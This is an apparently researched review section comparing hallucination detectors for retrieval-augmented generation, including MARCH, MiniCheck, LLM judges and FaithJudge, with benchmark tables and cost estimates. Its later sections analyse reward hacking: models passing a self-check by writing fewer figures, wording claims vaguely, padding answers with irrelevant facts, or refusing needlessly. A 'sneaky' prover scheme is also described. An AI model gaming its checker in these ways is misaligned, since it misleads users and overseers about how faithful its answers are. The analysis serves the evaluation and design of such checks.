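*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a fixed order of priorities. If one response answers and the other refuses, the answer should be preferred when the documents contain the information, and the refusal when they don't. If both responses answer, the more faithful one should be preferred. Completeness matters only when they are equally faithful, and conciseness only when they are also equally complete. The benchmark has eight groups of about 250 pairs, and each group tests one of these decisions. Some pairs come from earlier human ratings. For others, a language model wrote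 the worse response, for example by adding false claims to an answer or padding it with quotations.

LLM judges often prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore present each pair of responses in both orders and give credit only if the judge picks the better response both times. They call the resulting score consistent accuracy, and random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the consistent accuracy of the models they tested. The two MARCH columns come from Li and colleagues.

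| Group | Llama 3.1 8B | MARCH-General | MARCH-STEM | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answer exists | 28.0 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 64.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Refusal, no answer exists | 43.2 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 34.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
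| Completeness, question answering | 23.2 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 48.4 | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 41.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 56.2 | 60.6 | 63.7 | – |
| Conciseness, question answering | 11.4 | 48.1 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 20.4 | 15.3 | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 21.3 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Average | 29.7 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 45.8 | 51.9 | 55.3 | – |

On average, both MARCH models beat GPT-4o and match DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Li and colleagues leave out MiniCheck and the two best models in the original results, o1 and o3-mini (52.6).

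MARCH-STEM's parity with DeepSeek-R1 comes from its conciseness scores. It leads by more than 23 points in both conciseness groups but trails by 18 on faithfulness in question answering and by 54 on recognising that an answer exists. Without the conciseness groups, DeepSeek-R1 averages 61.4, GPT-4o 55.1 and MARCH-STEM 54.0. Strong judges do badly on conciseness because they favour long answers. In the question-answering group, the better response averages 116 tokens and the padded one 281, and o1 scores below chance. MARCH's model doesn't seem to have this bias, which is welcome but has little to do with checking facts.

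### Which scoring rule MARCH's results used

Li and colleagues do not say whether their model judged each pair in both orders. They took the scores of all the other models, including untrained Llama, from Xu and colleagues. They seem to have calculated the MARCH scores differently. With 250 pairs, each success adds 0.4 points, so a single count can't produce 57.8 or 38.1. They must have averaged several runs or used some other rule.

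If they credited each judgement separately, guessing would score 50%, and MARCH's averages of 51.6 and 52.3 would be barely better than a coin toss. The change of rule could also account for the whole improvement over Llama. Let $C$ be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and $I$ the share on which its choice changes with the order. It is right in exactly one order on the second kind, so its average accuracy over single judgements is

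$$
\text{accuracy} = C + \frac{I}{2}
$$

Llama's $C$ is 29.7%. If it changed its choice on 44% of pairs, its accuracy by this rule would be 51.7% without any training. A rate of 44% is plausible for a small model, because six stronger judges changed their choice on 12% to 50% of pairs, depending on the length of the texts.

MARCH's scores also lie closer together than the other models'. MARCH-General's range from 37 to 64, while DeepSeek-R1's range from 20 to 92. All four of MARCH's conciseness scores are between 44 and 51. We would expect this from a model that often guesses and gets credit for single judgements, but the evidence is circumstantial. If Li and colleagues required both orders, the improvement over Llama is real and large.

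A judge's scores on the two refusal groups can be added to give a measure that works under either rule. With separate credit for each judgement, a judge that picks the refusal 60% of the time regardless of the documents scores 60% when no answer exists and 40% when one does, for a total of 100. Requiring both orders can only lower the total. A judge therefore needs a total well above 100 to show that it can tell the two situations apart, assuming that its general tendency to pick refusals is the same in both groups.

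DeepSeek-R1 and o1 both total about 144, GPT-4o 116, MiniCheck 114, MARCH-STEM 102 and MARCH-General 95. The MARCH models pick refusals more often than the strong judges do, and there is no sign that they pick them in the cases where they should. Training may have encouraged this, since a Solver that states no figures can't fail the check.

MiniCheck has the opposite weakness. It nearly always scores an answer higher than a refusal, even when the answer is invented, probably because no passage directly supports a sentence such as "the documents do not contain this information". A RAG system that uses a support classifier should therefore detect refusals separately before checking anything else.

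On faithfulness, though, MiniCheck equals o1 in question answering and beats it by 11 points on summaries. Part of that lead comes from the scoring. MiniCheck rates each response separately and the higher rating wins, so the order of the responses can't affect the result, and guessing would score 50%. If o1 changed its choice on a quarter of the summary pairs when the order was reversed, it would be right in about 72% of single judgements, slightly above MiniCheck's 70.4%. Even so, roughly matching o1 is a good result for a 7-billion-parameter classifier, and MARCH's model is clearly behind both in question answering.

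### Verdicts on single answers

A live system usually has only one answer to check. Tamber and colleagues compared prompted judges and trained detectors on this task, using four sets of human-labelled summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. For each judge, it shows the results from whichever of three prompts had the best average.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
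|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high, prompted | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, trained | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

The best judge scores about 4 points higher than the best trained detector. At similar sizes, the trained detector does better, with MiniCheck almost 6 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. HHEM has only 110 million parameters and scores nearly as high as Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama 3.3 70B first separated the claims for HHEM to check.

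A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 67.8% across the three prompts, and GPT-4o's from 73.0% to 77.4%. Anyone who uses a small model as a judge needs some labelled answers to choose its prompt.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is hard for both LLM judges and trained detectors because it uses articles on which earlier detectors disagreed. In the original test, GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.65%, and the best trained detector, a version of HHEM, reached 55.68%.

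Human labels can improve a judge without training it. FaithJudge puts nine annotated summaries of the same article into the prompt, which raised o3-mini-high's best score on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0% and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 79.5%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.9% to 71.9%, higher than any judge scored without the examples, but Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. The method suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles, but a live system constantly gets new questions and documents that have no annotated answers.

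General examples are easier to provide. Seo and colleagues put the same nine worked examples into every prompt, which improved nearly all the models they tested. o1's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, rose from 85.4 to 88.7.

### Longer reasoning and unfamiliar material

Seo and colleagues used 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, a collection assembled for testing MiniCheck. The other three are SciFact, which contains scientific claims; HoVer, whose claims depend on several documents; and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. The table gives macro F1 scores calculated after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels. The two prompted models had the nine examples in their prompts.

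| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, prompted | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |

The overall scores are higher than a weighted average of the groups, probably because the group scores average F1 over small datasets.

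MiniCheck is within 4 points of o1 on the two easier groups, and on LLM-AggreFact it slightly outscores a prompted model ten times its size. But it falls 10 points behind o1 on HoVer and 16 behind on CoverBench. Testing it only on news summaries would not show how badly it handles financial tables.

More suitable training data closes part of the gap. Seo and colleagues had a large Llama model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another article. The model repeated this to build chains of facts, which it combined into statements that need several documents to verify. Removing a document or changing a detail made a statement unsupported. Adding 25,200 such examples to the training set of an 8-billion-parameter verifier raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. The resulting verifier, ClearCheck, beats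 the prompted Llama 3.3 70B on HoVer but not on CoverBench, so a trained verifier transfers best to material that resembles its training examples.

Training can also make a judge worse at recognising correct refusals. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained as a judge, recognised a correct refusal in 43.2% of pairs, while Skywork-8B, a model of similar size trained to judge responses, did so in 12.0%. They suspect that training on general preferences teaches judges to favour any substantive answer over a refusal.

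All these judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rankings may not hold for the models used in late 2026. Better general reasoning should help most on material like CoverBench, where small verifiers were weakest. It may help less with marking exact words, a task where small trained models beat a prompted GPT-5 on RAGTruth.

### When the labels are wrong

Seo and colleagues found that 117 of their 1,749 statements (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. They warn against extending these percentages from their filtered and balanced sample to the full datasets.

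Random label errors would lower every verifier's score and shrink the differences, but they should change the order only by chance. After the corrections, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of the nine verifiers tested without worked examples. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's exact position means little, since the verifiers in fourth and sixth place had 81.7 and 81.2, but the reversal with o1 is too large to dismiss in the same way. The labels that were removed or corrected must have agreed with MiniCheck more often than with o1.

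The method of finding errors probably contributed. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, disputed it with reasoning that three LLM judges approved. Every correction therefore moved a label towards a language model's verdict, and nobody looked for wrong labels that all four models had accepted. The corrections may all be right, since two people had to agree on each, but the search could only favour verifiers that reason like those four models. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may reason similarly.

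People also disagree about what counts as an error. The FaithBench annotators, most of them specialists, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) on clearly faithful and clearly unwanted cases. Alpha dropped to 0.58 when they also had to separate out questionable cases. Both figures are from after a round of discussion, and before it agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

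FaithJudge caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations, but it also flagged 13% of the faithful ones, 57% of the questionable ones and 40% of those with benign additions. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the user, since a law firm may want to know about every addition while someone summarising the news may not care.

### What an explanation is worth

Unlike a plain classifier, an LLM judge can explain its verdict. The explanation helps a reviewer find the relevant passage, but it doesn't always give the reason for the verdict. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six models gave for their correct choices on ContextualJudgeBench. When they counted only choices made on the right criterion, accuracy dropped by about 20 points on average. The explanations were mostly sound for choices about refusals and faithfulness, but judges often picked the right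 response for a wrong reason when the criterion was completeness or conciseness. The 20-point figure is approximate because GPT-4o can also misjudge explanations.

A good explanation can also support a wrong verdict. In the label review by Seo and colleagues, people checked 344 statements and found that the reasoning approved by the three LLM judges was plainly wrong for 68 (20%) of them. The sample consisted of disagreements with the original labels, so the error rate would be lower on ordinary statements. But a reviewer who reads only the explanation and not the document would have little protection against such errors.

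Trained verifiers can write explanations too. ClearCheck can reason before its verdict or give the verdict at once, and Seo and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. They recommend the reasoning because it lets people detect possible errors. MARCH's Checker simply gives a cited document and a number for each question, which was enough to expose the misleading range in the Guadeloupe case.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

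An LLM judge may favour answers written by the same model or a related one (self-preference). When checking for hallucinations, it would then miss more errors in those answers than in others. The risk is greatest in the most convenient setup, where a company uses one model both to write answers and to judge them.

MARCH's Checker never reads the Solver's prose, which gives it some protection. A classifier such as MiniCheck reads the claim but writes nothing. But its training examples came partly from a large Llama model, so it may be better at recognising the kinds of error such a model generates.

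Self-preference was probably a minor problem in the evaluation of MARCH's answers. The judge was a Qwen model and the main MARCH model derives from Llama, so a preference for Qwen's writing would more likely have lowered MARCH's scores than raised them. In the Qwen3-8B runs, the same judge presumably scored the answers before and after training, so a constant preference would cancel out in the comparison.

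FaithBench's labels could be used to measure self-preference by comparing how often GPT-4o misses errors in its own summaries and in other models' summaries. But annotators found unwanted hallucinations in only about 25 of GPT-4o's summaries (39%), so only a very strong preference would be distinguishable from chance.

### What each check costs

Prices change quickly, but computation is easy to estimate. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for every token it reads or writes. Suppose the documents contain 1,000 tokens, the answer 100, an LLM judge's written reasoning 300, MARCH's questions 100, and each Checker reply 200. Suppose also that the instructions are short enough to ignore.

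| Check | Weights (billions) | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole answer | 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.2 |
| MiniCheck, whole answer | 7 | 1,100 | 15 |
| MARCH's questions and one Checker reply | 8 | 1,500 | 24 |
| MARCH's questions and five Checker replies | 8 | 2,300 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 70 | 1,400 | 196 |

The 70-billion-parameter judge needs about 13 times as much computation as MiniCheck, but its average balanced accuracy was less than one point higher in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues. The computation needed by GPT-4o and o1 can't be estimated in the same way because OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

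MARCH would probably feel slower to a user than the operation counts suggest, because much of its work has to happen in sequence. A classifier reads the text once and returns a score, whereas a judge has to write its reasoning one token at a time. MARCH's Checker also can't begin until the Proposer has finished its questions, though the five replies can be generated in parallel.

Majority voting among LLM judges is a poor use of extra computation. Xu and colleagues tried votes among three different judges and among ten replies from the same judge. The panels rarely beat their best member, and the repeated replies rarely beat a single reply. On FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues found that panels of three and four models reached 80.7% and 80.2%, below the 84.0% of o3-mini-high alone. Neither result directly tests MARCH's vote, which is on short factual answers, but both are reasons to measure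 that vote's benefit before adopting it.

### Choosing between them

A small trained verifier is better than an LLM judge for checking large numbers of answers against fairly short passages of ordinary text. It costs little to run, its verdict doesn't depend on the order of responses or the wording of a prompt, and a company can use it without sending private documents elsewhere. Users can also adjust the score at which it flags an answer, so a hospital can accept more false alarms than a shop would.

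A strong LLM judge with worked examples is worth its cost when the answers depend on tables or on several documents at once, or when the standard keeps changing. It is also safer when many questions have no answer in the documents, because MiniCheck often scored an invented answer above a refusal. None of the strong judges above is reliable for judging conciseness.

MARCH's question-and-answer check is most attractive for documents with many numbers, in fields where no one has labelled errors. Until someone measures its precision and recall, it makes sense to use it alongside a general verifier, which can cover claims without numbers.

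Neither kind of detector is accurate enough to block answers automatically when errors are rare. If 5% of answers contained unsupported claims and FaithJudge performed as it did on FaithBench, only about a quarter of the answers it flagged would contain such claims. Ordinary answers should be easier to check than FaithBench's, but few systems have nine annotated summaries to put in the judge's prompt.

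Using both kinds in sequence can save money. If MiniCheck gave a clear score to 80% of answers and the 70-billion-parameter judge checked only the rest, the average check would take about 55 trillion operations instead of 196 trillion. This is worthwhile only if MiniCheck's clear scores are usually right on the company's own documents, and testing that takes many labels. With 20 known errors, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, and reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 known errors.

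## How training can weaken the check

MARCH uses the same weights to generate the answers, the questions and the Checker's replies, so its check changes as the Solver learns. The reward can therefore rise because the Solver reads the documents more accurately or because the check has become easier to pass. A trained verifier such as MiniCheck applies the same standard to every answer because its weights no longer change.

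### The drop in questions

Li and colleagues looked for signs that the check was getting easier and found one on the STEM set, where the average number of questions per answer fell during training. It fell faster when they trained the Checker as well as the Solver. Their plot covers about 120 updates, and its vertical axis runs from 1.5 to 5.5 questions. If the axis fits the curves closely, the averages ranged from above five to below two, with the lowest presumably late in the run that trained both roles. An average of 1.5 would mean that at least a quarter of the answers had one question or none.

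They call this strategy "less said, less leaked" and treat it as possible reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They attribute it to the Proposer learning to leave out risky claims. But the training formula has no term for the Proposer's text, so the incentive acts more directly on the Solver, which can give the Proposer less to ask about by writing fewer figures.

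The Proposer can still change through the shared weights. Its list of questions looks much like the Checker's list of replies, with a bracketed answer at the end of each entry, so a habit of writing shorter lists could carry over from one role to the other. That might explain why training the Checker makes the drop steeper. Or the second text may make each update change the model more.

Giving the trained Solver's answers to the untrained Proposer would show which role caused the drop in questions. If the number of questions stayed low, the Solver would be leaving out figures. If it recovered, the trained Proposer would be skipping figures that are still in the answer. The second case is worse for faithfulness because users would still read those figures unchecked.

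### Why shorter answers pass more often

Suppose an answer has $n$ checked claims and each one matches with probability $p$, independently of the others. The answer passes only if they all match:

$$
P(\text{pass}) = p^n
$$

With $p = 0.95$, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. To pass as often as the shorter answer, the longer one would need $p$ to be about 98.7%, which means eliminating three-quarters of the mismatches. Leaving out 15 claims has the same effect on the reward and requires no improvement in reading. Dropping even one of five claims raises the pass rate from 77% to 81%, about as much as raising $p$ from 95% to 96% for all five.

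The mismatches include the Checker's own mistakes, so even a Solver that never misread a document would benefit from writing less. The effect is probably weaker in practice than calculated here, because errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. If most mismatches fell in the same few answers, long answers would pass more often than the formula predicts.

The drop in the number of questions also makes MARCH's training curves hard to interpret. On the STEM set, the share of answers that passed rose from almost none to about 35%. If each answer had five questions at the start of training and each question matched 55% of the time, about 5% of answers would pass. With two questions and the same match rate, about 30% would pass. Fewer questions could therefore produce most of the rise without any improvement in the match rate.

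The "accuracy" curve, which presumably shows how often the two roles agreed, rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 on the STEM set, but dropping the hardest questions would also raise it. Li and colleagues point out that reward and accuracy were both higher when they trained both roles, but the number of questions also fell fastest in that setting. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the model improved, because the Proposer had no part in them.

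### A minimum of three questions

Li and colleagues' remedy is to tell the Proposer in its prompt to write at least $k$ questions, for example $k = 3$. In their plot, the number of questions stayed higher and much steadier in the runs with this instruction. They conclude that a system can be accurate without losing "informational density".

The plot supports a narrower conclusion, because it shows the number of questions but not how much information the answers contain. Li and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the runs with a minimum number of questions, so we can't tell whether the extra questions made the model more faithful. The prompt they print has no minimum, which suggests that the main results come from runs without one.

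A minimum count also leaves the choice of questions open. If three questions about figures each have a 99% chance of matching, all three pass 97% of the time, compared with 77% for five questions at 95% each. The incentive to ask fewer questions becomes an incentive to ask easier ones, such as questions about a year that appears in every document.

The five questions about the Guadeloupe answer would easily have met the minimum, even though they left most of its claims unchecked. If an answer contained only one number, the Proposer would have to ask about that number three times, which adds almost nothing to the check, or invent a claim. An invented claim could then produce a mismatch and a penalty for a correct answer.

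Measuring coverage would work better than counting questions. A program can check that each number in an answer has a question, and send the list of questions back to the Proposer if any are missing. This would stop the Proposer from skipping numbers, but the Solver could still leave them out of the answer.

### Answers with no questions

An answer that yields no questions gets the top reward under the printed formula. The paper describes no exception for this case, although the training code may contain one.

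This case should be common, because the correct answer to many multi-step questions is a person or a place and may contain no number. It could also occur by accident if the Proposer writes its list in the wrong format. The program that extracts the questions requires a fixed format and may otherwise find nothing to check.

Giving these answers a reward of −1 instead would penalise a correct name and teach the model to add unrequested numbers. Leaving them out of the update is safer because the model would then learn nothing from them.

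Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoid the problem with a different formula. (This is a third group, separate from those behind the binary reward and MMOA-RAG.) They train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model MARCH starts from, to write long answers from memory. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and web pages support $F$ of them, the main part of the reward is

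$$
R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{F}{T+1}
$$

Adding 1 to the denominator avoids dividing by zero. It also gives an answer with no claims a reward of 0, the lowest value, and gives a longer answer a higher reward than a shorter one of equal accuracy. The table compares the two rewards when each claim has a 95% chance of passing.

| Number of claims | Chance of the top zero-tolerance reward | Average of $F/(T+1)$ |
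|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, by the printed formula | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.90 |

### When the model writes more but says less of use

Rewarding longer answers creates a different problem, because the model can add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision (the share of its claims that the web pages supported) and for detail, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

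They tested two additions to the reward. A detail term, $\lambda \log(1+F)$, gives a bonus for supported claims. A relevance term adds $\mu = 0.1$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The judge is the starting model, which first writes its own answer and then compares the two. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

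| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

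In this table, the model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than before, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding only precision makes answers shorter and less detailed. The formula probably explains the increase. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims have support, adding ten safe facts raises $F/(T+1)$ from 0.73 to 0.78. Those facts need not answer the question, which fits the drop in win rate.

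Their evidence for lost detail comes from an earlier stage of training. They had the starting model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they next trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs of similar length, because otherwise the more precise answer would usually be the shorter one.

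The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The detail term's effect is harder to assess. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 40 supported claims adds less than 0.003 to the reward, which seems too little to explain a rise from 30.0 to 38.3 claims. Some of that rise may be ordinary variation between training runs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the bonus is large enough to affect training, and the win rate falls below 50% even with the relevance term.

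MARCH's reward encourages omission rather than padding, but it does not encourage relevance. Neither the Proposer nor the Checker receives the user's question, so if the user asked what the footbridge repairs cost, an answer that gave only the reopening date would pass. A relevance term like the one above would be easy to add, since its judge needs only the question and the two answers.

### What else could go wrong in MARCH

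Li and colleagues observed only one of these effects, the fall in the number of questions. The others follow from the reward or have appeared in other systems.

| Effect | In MARCH | In other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | Observed on the STEM set | – |
| Supported but irrelevant answers | Possible | Observed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues |
| Needless refusals | Possible | "I don't know" became common under the binary reward |
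| Vaguer figures | Possible | – |
| A Checker that guesses instead of replying "Cannot answer" | Possible | – |
| New misreadings shared by both roles | Possible | – |

A refusal contains no figures, so it passes the check like any other answer that produces no questions. Training probably did not replace many of MARCH's correct answers with refusals, because accuracy on multi-step questions rose. But the best model trained from plain Llama still fails to answer about 62% of those questions correctly, and Li and colleagues do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

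Vague wording is a less obvious way to avoid the check. "The repairs cost several million pounds" gives the Proposer no exact number to ask about, and the documents support it. The "more than 50%" in the Guadeloupe answer avoided the check in a similar way, but one case doesn't show that training makes vague wording more common. Counting the exact figures in answers to the same questions before and after training would reveal an increase in vague wording, but faithfulness benchmarks wouldn't, because a vague statement is usually faithful.

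The Checker's own reward may do more damage. A Checker that replies "Cannot answer" in agreement with the majority always gets −1, even when the documents lack the figure, because that reply never equals a number, while a guessed number has a chance of matching.

Suppose the Solver invents the claim that 40 people worked on the footbridge. At the start of training, the Checker might correctly reply "Cannot answer". Training makes it more likely to guess a number instead. Because the same model invented the original figure, its guess could well be 40. If so, the Checker would become worse at catching invented figures. A simple way to look for this would be to record how often it replies "Cannot answer" during training.

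Rewarding agreement could also produce new misreadings that both roles share, and the mixed FACTS Grounding results do not settle whether it did.

### Using a checker that does not change

The most direct remedy is to keep the Proposer and the Checker out of training, which none of MARCH's runs did. Even the runs that trained only on the Solver's answers changed the other two roles, because all three share weights, and the number of questions fell in those runs too.

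A frozen copy of the starting model could take over both roles. Training already keeps such a copy as the reference policy, so this wouldn't require a new model. The frozen copy would keep asking about figures and replying "Cannot answer" as it did at the start. However, the system would lose the higher multi-step accuracy that came with training the Checker, and a small model may not be a good checker to begin with. *MarsRL*, which trains a Solver, a Verifier and a Corrector on reasoning problems, describes open models as too weak at criticising and correcting solutions without further training.

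A larger separate checker avoids that weakness but takes more compute. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract and verify claims, and it ran on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to update the model's weights. Running many requests in parallel cut the time for each answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They scored the final model with a different extractor and verifier, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one checker. They had no human ratings to confirm this.

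Their results also show the limits of a fixed checker. It can't become more lenient, but the writer can still learn to evade it, as the model trained on precision alone did by adding irrelevant facts. The reward therefore has to fall when the writer evades the question. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses an LLM to test whether the evidence supports each sentence of the model's reasoning, and adds a second reward for a correct final answer, which the model loses if it refuses needlessly. MARCH could do the same on its existing training sets, which include reference answers, but most private document collections have none.

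Another option is a list of required facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training begins, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. In MARCH, a fixed model could write questions in advance from the documents and the user's request. The list of questions couldn't shrink during training, and checking an answer against it would show if the answer left out the cost of the repairs. This check would miss unexpected additions, such as the invented payer, so MARCH would still need the Proposer.

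### Separate rewards and planted errors

To keep learning, the Checker needs a reward that doesn't fall when it correctly contradicts the Solver. MarsRL gives each agent a separate reward because a shared one can credit an agent for a result it did not help produce. Separate rewards are easier to assign for reasoning problems with known answers than for RAG, where it is usually unknown whether each claim is correct.

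Prover-verifier training is one way to get known values. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version on school mathematics in 2024. They rewarded one model, the helpful prover, for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier learnt from the known answers which solutions were right. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

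In RAG, the sneaky prover could take an answer that agrees with the documents and change one detail, such as £2.4 million to £4.2 million. No annotator would be needed to locate the error, so training could reward the Proposer for asking about that figure and the Checker for giving the original one. The Proposer would no longer gain by skipping figures, because if it asked about only 3 of an answer's 20, it would find a randomly placed error at most 15% of the time, however good the Checker was.

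The training would also need to include unaltered answers, with a penalty for disputing them. Otherwise, the two roles could earn full reward by disputing every answer. But if the starting answer already contained a misread figure, the Checker would lose reward for correcting it. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment does not show how much such mistakes would matter, because it used school mathematics problems with known answers.

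## Errors that retrieved documents cannot reveal

Better training could help a checker read its documents more accurately, but the checker would still compare an answer only with those documents. Even a checker that made no reading errors would pass an answer copied from an out-of-date council notice. It would also reject a true claim if the search had missed the page that supports it.

### Errors in tools that lawyers use

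Legal research tools make some errors that a claim check could catch and others that it couldn't. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three RAG products (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. This definition covers truth as well as faithfulness, so it includes errors copied from an unsuitable source.

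Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but 62% of its answers were incomplete (refusals or answers without a proper source). Among complete answers, about a fifth of those from Lexis and nearly half of those from each of the other two tools were hallucinated.

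Magesh and colleagues could suggest causes for the hallucinations because the products list the documents they retrieve. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | Could a claim check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% | Not if the answer agrees with the wrong documents |
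| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% | Not if the answer reports the source correctly |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% | Usually, if the checker reads better than the writer |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% | Yes, if the documents contradict the user |

A claim check is most likely to catch reasoning errors. In one case, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued, so a careful checker with the same passage could have caught the mistake. Going by this rough division of errors, a good check would have helped Westlaw much more than Lexis.

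The division is rough because a tool that finds the wrong document may also misdescribe it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated term. A checker might have detected that the source did not cover the doctrine.

Magesh and colleagues give 20 examples of hallucinations, about three-quarters of which misstate the source they name. Checking those against the named source could catch the error. MARCH's current questions would probably miss all 20, because none depends on a wrong number.

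The products have changed since 2024. The legal research site LLRX, in *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises reading the study with caution because it seems to have tested older versions. But misstated sources are still reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools and includes only cases that came to light, so it doesn't give an error rate.

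### False, outdated and planted documents

Suppose an audit in 2023 raised the final cost of the footbridge repairs to £2.7 million, but the search returns only the council notice from 2022, which gives £2.4 million. The answer "£2.4 million" is faithful to the notice but out of date. MARCH's Checker would find the same figure there and pass the answer.

An outdated document can also lead a checker to reject a correct answer. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes when asked whether someone under a domestic-violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states. Magesh and colleagues marked this as a hallucination because the article the tool cited reported that the circuit's appeals court had struck down the federal ban. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, which made the answer broadly right, but a checker using the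 old article would still reject it.

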